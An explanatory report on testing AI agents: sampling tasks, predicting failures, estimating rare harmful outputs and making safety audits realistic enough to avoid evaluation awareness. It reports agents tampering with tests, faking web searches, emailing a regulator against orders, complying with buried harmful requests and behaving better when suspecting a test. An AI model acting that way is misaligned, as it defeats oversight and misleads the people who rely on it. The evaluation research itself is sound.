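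For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, Category Partition cut the cost of an evaluation from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 percentage points. Almost all of this saving came from running 100 tasks instead of 500. Choosing 100 tasks at random would typically have cost $45, with an error of about 3.3 points. On USACO, however, Category Partition's error was more than three times that of random choice. A tester with new scenarios can't know which result to expect. Random choice is the safer default because the tester can calculate its likely error from the number of tasks.

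Difficulty ratings have a clearer benefit when the number of runs is limited. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53.0 percent of the tasks that the model rated hardest, compared with 27.4 percent of randomly chosen ones. The ratings don't seem to depend on a recent or powerful judge, since Asgari and colleagues found a similar overall pattern with the older GPT-4o mini. Its training data ends before several of the benchmarks appeared, which makes it less likely that the judges had memorised the tasks.

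The benefit of choosing tasks by difficulty rating nearly disappears if money is the limit, because agents use more steps on difficult tasks. The 100 tasks rated hardest on SWE-bench Verified cost $80 to run, compared with $45 for a random 100. Each failure found cost about $1.51 with the ratings and $1.64 without. Rating all 500 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 costs another $8, which raises the $1.51 to $1.66 if the tester uses the ratings only once. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with more programming languages, each failure cost about $2.35 with the ratings and $1.95 with random choice.

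These agents failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so a random sample already contained many failures. Ratings might save much more when an agent rarely fails, as in the parking tests, where nearly every randomly chosen run succeeded.

### Why a search for failures distorts the failure rate

GPT 5.2 Codex failed 136 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 27.2 percent. A tester who ran only the 100 tasks rated hardest would see a failure rate of 53 percent. A sample gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate if the chance of selecting a task is unrelated to whether the agent will fail it, but a search for failures deliberately favors tasks the agent is likely to fail.

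Testing only the scenarios most likely to fail overstates an agent's failure rate, and running more of them doesn't correct this. Suppose the shop has 1,000 scenarios, of which 100 involve very stubborn customers. Its agent fails half of those and 5 percent of the other 900, for an overall failure rate of 9.5 percent. If the tester runs only the stubborn customers, the measured rate is 50 percent. Repeating each of those scenarios ten times makes that figure more precise but brings it no closer to 9.5 percent.

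The distortion can also reverse a comparison between two versions of an agent. For example, an update might reduce failures with stubborn customers from 50 to 30 percent but raise failures with everyone else from 5 to 10 percent. The update would look like a large improvement on the scenarios chosen to expose failures, even though failures over all 1,000 scenarios would rise from 95 to 120.

Testers who deliberately run some kinds of scenario more often can sometimes correct the measured failure rate by giving those kinds less weight. To do this, they must know each scenario's chance of being selected. If they always run the 100 scenarios with the highest scores, the rest have no chance of being selected, so weighting can't recover their results.

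A tester who wants both to find failures and to estimate the success rate can simply divide the runs between the two aims. On SWE-bench Verified, running 50 random tasks costs about $23 and gives an estimate of the success rate with a median error of 5 points. Running the 50 tasks rated hardest costs about $42 and finds 29 failures. Together, the two sets would reveal about 40 different failures for no more than $65, allowing for a few tasks that appear in both. Spending all 100 runs on the hardest tasks would find 53 failures for $80 but give no usable estimate of the success rate. The tester has to report the two sets separately, because pooling them would distort that estimate.

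Item response theory offers a partial exception. If the tester already knows how difficult each task is, they can still estimate the agent's ability from its results on hard tasks, just as a good mark means more in a difficult exam. Ge and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly choosing the most informative task, which is one the agent has about a 50 percent chance of passing. Their starting estimate was based on the known abilities of the agent's language model and of the surrounding software. The advantage over random choice was greatest in the first few tasks and had disappeared after about 40. The method also requires other agents' results for every task, which a team with new scenarios won't have.

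### Is a hard scenario also a dangerous one?

The difficulty predictors above were trained on whether agents completed their tasks, but a safety tester wants to know whether an agent will do harm. An agent that can't work out a complicated refund and passes the customer to a human has failed without doing much damage. An agent can also do harm while completing an easy task, for example by deleting the shop's only backups when asked to free some disk space.

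A test that looks like a safety test can also count slow runs as failures. In the parking task, a run fails if the car hits another vehicle or runs out of time, so a classifier trained on those labels predicts failures without separating collisions from slow parking. A tester who cares only about collisions would have to label them separately and train on far fewer examples.

Krsteski and Meyer note that agents working near the limit of their ability may exploit shortcuts, and they cite research in which difficult tasks made people more dishonest. If so, a very hard programming task could be a good place to look for an agent that tampers with the tests instead of fixing the code. But they did not measure this, and other kinds of harm probably require competence, since an agent must be able to find payroll records before it can leak them. Agents can also misbehave without struggling with a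 difficult task, as some did in Anthropic's study when they tried to report people for pouring clean water into the ocean.

A person's sense of difficulty may also be a poor guide to what is difficult for the agent. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity, before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will succeed. On mathematics and programming questions, their predictions were much better than those based on features of the text, such as its length. The difficulty they detected was specific to the model and differed from difficulty for humans. The study used questions rather than agent tasks, and the method needs access to the model's internals, but the result suggests that a tester who picks scenarios because they look hard or dangerous may miss those that cause trouble for the agent being tested.

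In principle, the same methods could predict harm directly. A tester could fit the item response formula to data on whether each agent behaved safely, so that β measured how strongly a scenario tempts agents to misbehave and θ measured how well an agent resists. This is an inference from the work on task completion, and it assumes that one number can describe an agent's resistance to very different temptations. The fit would also need many runs with harmful behavior, which are scarce if the agents are mostly safe.

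The predictor's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenarios would lead the agent to do harm, and a predictor flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 8 harmful scenarios and 99 harmless ones, so only 7 percent of its warnings would be correct, but the tester would find 8 of the 10 harmful scenarios in 107 runs instead of 1,000. The other two would be among the 893 scenarios the tester skipped. If the tester then ran a random 100 of those as a check, there would be only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

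## How are rare and severe failures found?

A failure that occurs once in a million runs will probably never appear in an ordinary test, but an agent that handles millions of conversations will produce it repeatedly. To find such failures, testers can run the riskiest situations far more often than they occur in real use, then adjust the measured failure rate to account for the oversampling. They can also measure how close the agent comes to failing and extrapolate to a larger number of runs. Both methods can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but they can miss kinds of failure that are absent from their starting data.

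### The cost of waiting for a failure

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If an agent's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is about 5 percent. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. At $0.44 each, the median price of a τ-bench airline run, these runs would cost about $1.3 million.

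Smaller tests that find no failures rule out much less. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed one kind of misbehaviour in none of 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

The bound applies only to the population of situations the tester sampled from. If the shop picks 1,000 real customer requests at random and repeats each 3,000 times, it also has three million runs. But a kind of request that always makes the agent fail could still account for 0.3 percent of real requests, because the shop sampled only 1,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

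Large developers can take direct sampling further by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models, the median prediction differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI also replayed 120,000 runs of coding agents used by its employees, with another model simulating the tools. A model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

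Even at this scale, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the paper behind the method, suggests finding rarer failures by choosing riskier conversations and correcting for the resulting bias.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To choose riskier situations, a tester needs some idea of where the agent fails, but a reliable agent provides few examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents failed only once in 110,000 attempts, but it had failed much more often during training, and the training log contained those failures. Later surrogate models for parking and driving tests use the same idea.

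Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tried it on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a racing car, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. Each scenario is a track whose shape depends on 12 numbers. In the second, an agent has to keep a humanoid body standing from a given starting pose, and it fails if the body falls. The search works as follows:

1. It drops the earliest part of the training log, as Indago does.
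2. It trains a small predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the track or pose, the stage of training and the amount of random variation in the agent's actions.
3. It draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. It repeats this with a new random draw until the agent fails.

The table gives median results for five agents on each task.

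| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, choosing at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in runs | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time, choosing at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, using the predictor and including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The time saving was only 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, mainly because training the predictor took longer than the search. The training time matters less when each run is expensive, as it often is with language-model agents.

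Random choice is also a weak baseline. Replaying the poses that the humanoid agent had failed on in training took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, about a tenth as many as random choice needed. However, one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those poses, so replaying them found no failures even though the agent still failed on others. On the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and none of those tracks made the final agent fail again.

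### Correcting for the choice of scenarios

A search like this overstates the failure rate, but importance weighting can correct it. Let p(x) be the chance of scenario x in real use and q(x) its chance of selection in the test. Let c be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The estimated failure rate over n runs is:

(1/n) × the sum over all runs of c × p(x)/q(x)

Each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so it counts for less than one if the tester selected its scenario too often and more than one if the tester selected it too rarely.

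Suppose ordinary scenarios make up 99 percent of real use and the agent fails 0.01 percent of them. Unusual scenarios make up the other 1 percent, and the agent fails 5 percent of them. The tester makes 5,000 runs of each kind.

| | Ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 99% | 1% |
| Share of test runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 250 |
| Expected failures after weighting | 0.99 | 5 |

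About 2.5 percent of the test runs fail. Weighting reduces the 250.5 expected failures to 5.99, which gives the true failure rate of 0.06 percent.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. With 10,000 randomly chosen runs, the tester would expect only six failures, and the standard error would be about 41 percent of the failure rate. Splitting the runs equally between ordinary and unusual scenarios reduces it to 24 percent. Testing fewer unusual scenarios would reduce it further, because with an equal split the tester expects only 0.5 ordinary failures, and each one counts as much as 99 unusual failures. Uesato and colleagues prove that it is best to select each scenario in proportion to its frequency in real use multiplied by the square root of its chance of failure. Here that means 82 percent ordinary scenarios and 18 percent unusual ones, for a standard error of 20 percent,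 whereas a tester who only wanted to find failures would run only unusual scenarios.

Nobody knows the true chance of failure in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used their predictor's estimate instead. They measured how many runs it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 percent of the time. For driving, this took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are much smaller than for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to account for all the situations in which the agent fails.

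The estimates also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36 against each other. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

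Weighting can't correct for a kind of scenario that the tester never selects. Suppose a third kind makes up 0.1 percent of real use and the agent fails in it 20 percent of the time. The true failure rate is then about 0.08 percent. If this kind can't be selected, the estimate will stay at 0.06 percent however many runs the tester makes, and the results won't reveal the error.

A tiny chance of selection is only slightly better. If the tester selects the third kind once in 100,000 runs, each failure in it has a weight of 100. A test of 10,000 runs will usually contain no such failure, but a single one would raise the estimate from 0.06 to about 1.06 percent. Testers can avoid such extreme weights by choosing some scenarios at random from real use. If they choose a tenth of the runs this way, no weight can exceed 10.

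Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this safeguard with language models. They generated about 100,000 variations of each of several school maths problems and learned which variations caused failures. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They focused on the risky variations and weighted the results, which meant they needed up to 156 times fewer model answers for the same precision. Three models that all scored above 99.9 percent had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

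Agents' harmful actions presumably cluster in the same way. Weighting also requires the tester to know how common each scenario is in real use. The shop could estimate this from its customer records, but a safety tester who invents a scenario in which the agent could leak payroll data may have no idea how often something like it would occur.

### Do weaker versions fail in the same way?

Uesato and colleagues' approach assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions, though not necessarily as often. If training makes an agent 100 times less likely to fail on every track, the riskiest tracks remain the riskiest. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough if the finished agent failed in completely different ways.

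The assumption held well in their two tasks. Their estimates of the failure rate were close to the true values, which would have been unlikely if the finished agents had often failed where the predictor predicted little risk. But all the versions came from a single training run on one task, so they probably had a lot in common. Even in such simple tasks, the match between versions isn't perfect, since Xu and colleagues found outdated labels in the training logs.

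Researchers can deliberately weaken a language model by undoing some of its safety training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of five small open models to make harmful replies more common. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This is importance weighting applied to replies instead of scenarios. It matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

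In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended a model with an unsafe version of it in varying proportions. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, then extrapolated the trend to the original model. For the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times as many replies at identifying which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts.

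A reader commenting on their post imagined a case where this method would underestimate the risk. The original model calls the user a "numbskull" in one reply per million and a "buffoon" in ten per million, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The trend would then give an estimate of one insult per million replies, when the true rate is eleven. Reichherzer and colleagues met a similar problem when their models wrote longer code, because the altered models did not always reproduce every form of the failure. Their estimates were still within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases.

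Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained an altered model to produce events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest test, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is included. However, they used only two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

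The weights would be harder to control in long agent runs, because the differences between the two models multiply at every token. If the altered model were 5 percent more likely than the original to choose each of 200 tokens, it would be about 17,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Agent runs can contain many thousands of tokens, so the savings on short replies may not carry over to them.

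A new model can also fail in ways that its predecessors did not. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a predictor trained only on GPT-5's failures would have had no examples of it. Running GPT-5.1 on replayed old conversations would have revealed the problem before release, according to their later analysis. However, replay underestimated how common the problem would be in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

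The risk may be greater for harm that requires skill, because a weak agent's record doesn't help predict what only a stronger agent can do. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply if a user sends the same request a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Testers can use this probability to compare queries that have never caused a failure. A query with a 1 percent chance of causing a failure is riskier than one with a 0.001 percent chance, even if the model answered both safely.

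Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain a worse one. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

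ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose the fitted line predicts that the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01 percent chance of causing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. If p is the worst query's chance, each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln p by a quarter, so the forecast continues as follows.

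| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A low risk per query can also add up to a high risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both now old. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent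 for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of only the worst ten.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

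In another test, closer to agent safety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when the model had not yet favoured the misaligned answer under any instructions in the evaluation, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing an answer is much simpler than acting over many steps, so the result may not hold for agents.

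Jones and colleagues object to finding rare failures by optimising for them, for example by searching for the prompt that works best. The search may find a failure so rare that no real user would cause it, and it may miss a common one by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. The first objection is weaker against the method of Uesato and colleagues, who picked only from scenarios that could occur in normal use and weighted the results, but the second applies to any search. Forecasting has a similar weakness because it relies on later queries coming from the same population as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

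In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyzed the forecasting errors mathematically and found that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer direction, but can underestimate it if the evaluation misses a rare and dangerous kind of query. If such a kind makes up one in 30,000 queries, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 97 percent chance of missing it, but it has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 queries. When the evaluation misses it, the ten highest scores provide no information about the worst queries the model will face.

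Small changes in wording can matter as much as the kind of query. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the target model, the chance of a harmful reply sometimes rose by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the open model Phi-4, the chance rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They then used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded questions to reliably forecast the worst cases among the rest. Their weighted estimates covered any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly relied on one fixed sentence.

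Methods that alter a model need access to its internals, which outside testers usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only the replies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often the models write excessively long answers. They raised the length threshold in stages. If 10 percent of prompts produce answers above the first threshold, and 10 percent of similar prompts that also pass it produce answers above the second, the chance of passing the second is 1 percent. A few more stages reach much rarer events, and some estimates took only 200 replies. However, the prompts came from an artificial mathematical procedure, so the results don't show how often real users would get such answers.

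The staged approach also needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. Length is one such measure, and the shop could use the amount of money its agent wrongly refunds. Intermediate stages are much harder to define for an agent that either deletes a database or leaves it alone.

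## Should broken or unrealistic scenarios be removed before or after they run?

Testers should remove a fault before the run if they can recognise it without seeing how the agent behaves. Some faults appear only in finished runs, so testers will always have to remove some runs later. Removing runs afterwards is riskier, because a rule that drops a larger share of the harmless runs than of the harmful ones raises the measured failure rate even if the scenarios were sound.

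Lack of realism is the most troublesome fault in safety tests, because a model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom address this at different points. Petri can check each part of a scenario before the agent sees it, while Bloom scores finished runs so that testers can drop those that score badly.

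### Petri checks each message before the agent sees it

Petri's auditor model plays the user, writes the agent's background instructions and invents the tool results. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, and the agent has no memory of the abandoned branch.

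Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier to this process. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* explains how the current version works:

1. The auditor drafts a message, a tool result or the agent's background instructions.
2. A second model reads the draft, the conversation so far, the agent's tools and the original instruction. It scores the draft's realism from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.6, the draft goes to the agent.
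4. If the score is lower, the auditor learns what gave the test away and tries again.

Typical signs of an unrealistic scenario are names such as John Doe and Acme Corp, round sums of money and overly tidy tool results. If the second model fails to produce a valid score, the draft still goes through. Testers have to switch the filter on, so not every Petri result comes from filtered audits.

The filter repairs a scenario instead of rejecting it, so the tester keeps the scenario and avoids a wasted run. The filter isn't completely independent of the agent's behaviour, though, because its input includes the agent's earlier replies from the conversation.

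Anthropic also rewrote Petri's instructions by hand to give the auditor more background detail and make temptations appear later and less obviously. It tested the new instructions and the classifier separately and together on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 21.7 percent with the rewritten instructions, 37.2 percent with the classifier and 47.3 percent with both. For a model that had recognised the test in 20 of 100 audits, a 47.3 percent drop would leave about 11.

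These figures include only the suspicions that a model states. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, though most models misbehaved about as often as before. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the likely reason was that the temptations now came later and among routine material, so some models missed or ignored them.

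A lower rate of harmful actions can therefore mean that the agent never noticed the opportunity. Suppose a loophole in the shop's refund policy appears only on page 40 of a manual. If the agent never reads that page, the run provides no evidence about whether it would exploit the loophole. The tester can check each trajectory for the step where the agent reads the page, and count the runs without it separately.

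### Why some signs of a test have to stay

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness, which is an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from a poor simulation, which might include a user who behaves oddly or tools that give inconsistent results. Task-driven awareness comes from the task itself, which can raise suspicion by giving the agent unusual authority or an opportunity to sabotage research.

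Testers can remove the environmental cues without changing what the test is meant to measure, but removing a task cue usually changes it. For example, a test of whether an agent resists being shut down needs a threat of shutdown, even if the threat looks suspicious.

Souly and colleagues add that a test is not necessarily misleading when the task itself makes the agent suspicious. The agent would presumably be just as suspicious if it met the same task in real use. This argument is weaker for high-stakes tasks that companies don't yet give to agents, because nobody can check how an agent would react to them in real use.

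To separate the two kinds of cue, Souly and colleagues collected real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute, where they work, and recreated the same tasks in a simulation modelled closely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the same simulation gave agents a chance to sabotage safety research, every model rated those sessions as more test-like than real ones. The task itself probably accounts for most of that difference.

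Real conversations can also look like tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was more realistic. It tended to pick ordinary coding sessions over conversations in which people made harmful requests. A filter that rejected everything resembling a test would therefore reject some of the situations that safety testers most want to study.

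Petri's classifier reads the auditor's original instruction so it can avoid rejecting cues that the test needs. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is sometimes unclear and that the classifier can reject too much or too little. For example, if an agent can pay refunds without a manager's approval, the scenario may be carelessly written, or the missing approval may be what the test is meant to examine.

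### Making scenarios more realistic

Kissane and colleagues measured realism with a "realism win rate". A judge reads one simulated and one real transcript and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated one, so it should be about 50 percent if the judge can't tell them apart.

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real background instructions, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. In 50 audits, the auditor asked the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The real materials raised the win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent but did not significantly change how often the agent cheated. This suggests that the less realistic audits had not misled testers much about this behaviour. Kissane and colleagues warn that other models might behave differently, or might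 change their behaviour only when almost certain that a situation is real.

Real materials helped much less when the task made it obvious that it was a test. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the materials alone. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3 percent.

Improving individual messages may not help either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that imitates real users' messages. The tool raised the opening message's win rate from 23 to 47 percent but did not make whole audits more realistic. The judge still noticed the harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly. A filter that checks one message at a time could pass every message in a conversation that is implausible as a whole.

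*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes critique refinement, a method that uses about 30 model calls per message instead of one. The auditor writes four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises each version, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy picks whichever of the old and new versions is more realistic. After two rounds of this, the four surviving versions compete in a knockout.

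| Realism win rate | Standard Petri | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after refinement, the judges usually identified the audit. The method also made audits follow their original instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, whose audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of this measure. GPT-5.5 took the test's aim into account in only 9 percent of its criticisms, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8.

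Greater realism changed which failures appeared. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The more realistic audits never produced that combination of circumstances, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. The scores of the other three models rose. Sonnet 4.6, for example, went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, although it had refused when the auditor stated the harm openly. A tester who ran only the realistic audits would therefore miss the drastic actions, while the standard audits alone would miss much of the compliance with buried requests.

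Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran agents inside real coding software instead of an imitation. On a small set of coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 percent, but the other four models stayed at 3 percent or below. Anthropic now offers the technique as Dish, an add-on to Petri.

Scenarios can also start from real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. The judge scored only the continuation. The continuations had a win rate of 42 percent, compared with 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for audits the auditor invented from scratch. Across 900 audits, agents voiced a possible suspicion that they were in a test only five times and never said so outright.

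Lim and Neo used temptations that could arise in ordinary work. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. It would probably be harder to steer an ordinary coding session towards something rare, such as an attempt to shut the agent down.

The win rate may be unreliable. Menon found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. Moving the simulated transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. The judges' ratings of individual transcripts also conflicted with their choices between pairs. When they rated transcripts one at a time, every simulated transcript scored lower than every real one, which implies a win rate of zero. When they compared pairs, with the order balanced, the win rate was 28 to 45 percent with Sonnet 4.5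 and 4 to 7 percent with Opus 4.5.

Menon used only ten simulated and ten real transcripts, but the differences are large. Kissane and colleagues' main results also relied on Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so their 32.8 percent figure is better evidence that the real materials helped than it is of how often an agent would mistake the audit for real use. Menon recommends balancing the order and using several measures of realism.

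### Bloom scores the run afterwards

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool for measuring how often an agent shows a particular behaviour. They recommend Petri for discovering unexpected behaviour and Bloom for finding out how common it is. Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what the test should measure.
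2. It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. It runs the scenarios, playing the user and making up the tool results. Unlike Petri's auditor, it can't roll a conversation back.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of runs that score at least 7 for the behaviour. The judge can also score other features of a run, including how unrealistic it was, whether the test was invalid and whether the agent seemed to know it was being tested.

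Gupta and colleagues tried filtering on these three scores in a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself. The agent had to act as a neutral judge between several options, one of which was linked to Sonnet 4.5. They started with 150 runs and dropped any that scored 7 or more for at least one of the three faults. The measured rate of self-preference rose slightly, because the dropped runs had shown less of it.

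Filtering after the run lets the judge examine all of it, including faults that nobody could have predicted from the scenario. If the filter is too strict, the tester can restore the dropped runs without paying for new ones. But the tester has already paid for every dropped run, an expense that screening beforehand is meant to avoid.

The filter also depends on the judge's accuracy. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores, from Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with theirs at 0.86. That comparison covered the scores for the behaviour, not the fault scores used to decide which runs to drop.

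Testers can combine the two tools' approaches. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a version of Bloom built on Petri's software, includes Petri's realism filter as an option. Petri's judge also scores finished audits for repetitive loops, implausible scenarios and failures by the auditor. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises testers to read the transcripts of audits with poor scores and to drop or rerun those in which the audit itself failed.

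### How dropping runs can distort the rate

The increase that Gupta and colleagues saw after filtering has two possible explanations. Here is an invented example with 100 runs.

| | All runs | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful runs | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Rate of harm | 20% | 5% | 24% |

Perhaps the 20 dropped runs had badly simulated environments, and the agent behaved well because it noticed the flaws. If it would otherwise have done harm as often as in the other 80 runs, the true rate of harm is 24 percent, and dropping the 20 runs corrected the estimate.

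The table would look the same if all 100 scenarios were sound. Agents that turn down a harmful opportunity often explain what made them suspicious, and the judge may misclassify this as evaluation awareness. In that case, the true rate is 20 percent, and the filter has introduced an error by removing good behaviour.

A filter can also make an agent look safer than it is. A judge might call a run unrealistic because the agent did something shocking. If the filter drops 8 of the 20 harmful runs and 4 of the 80 harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful runs falls from 20 to 14 percent.

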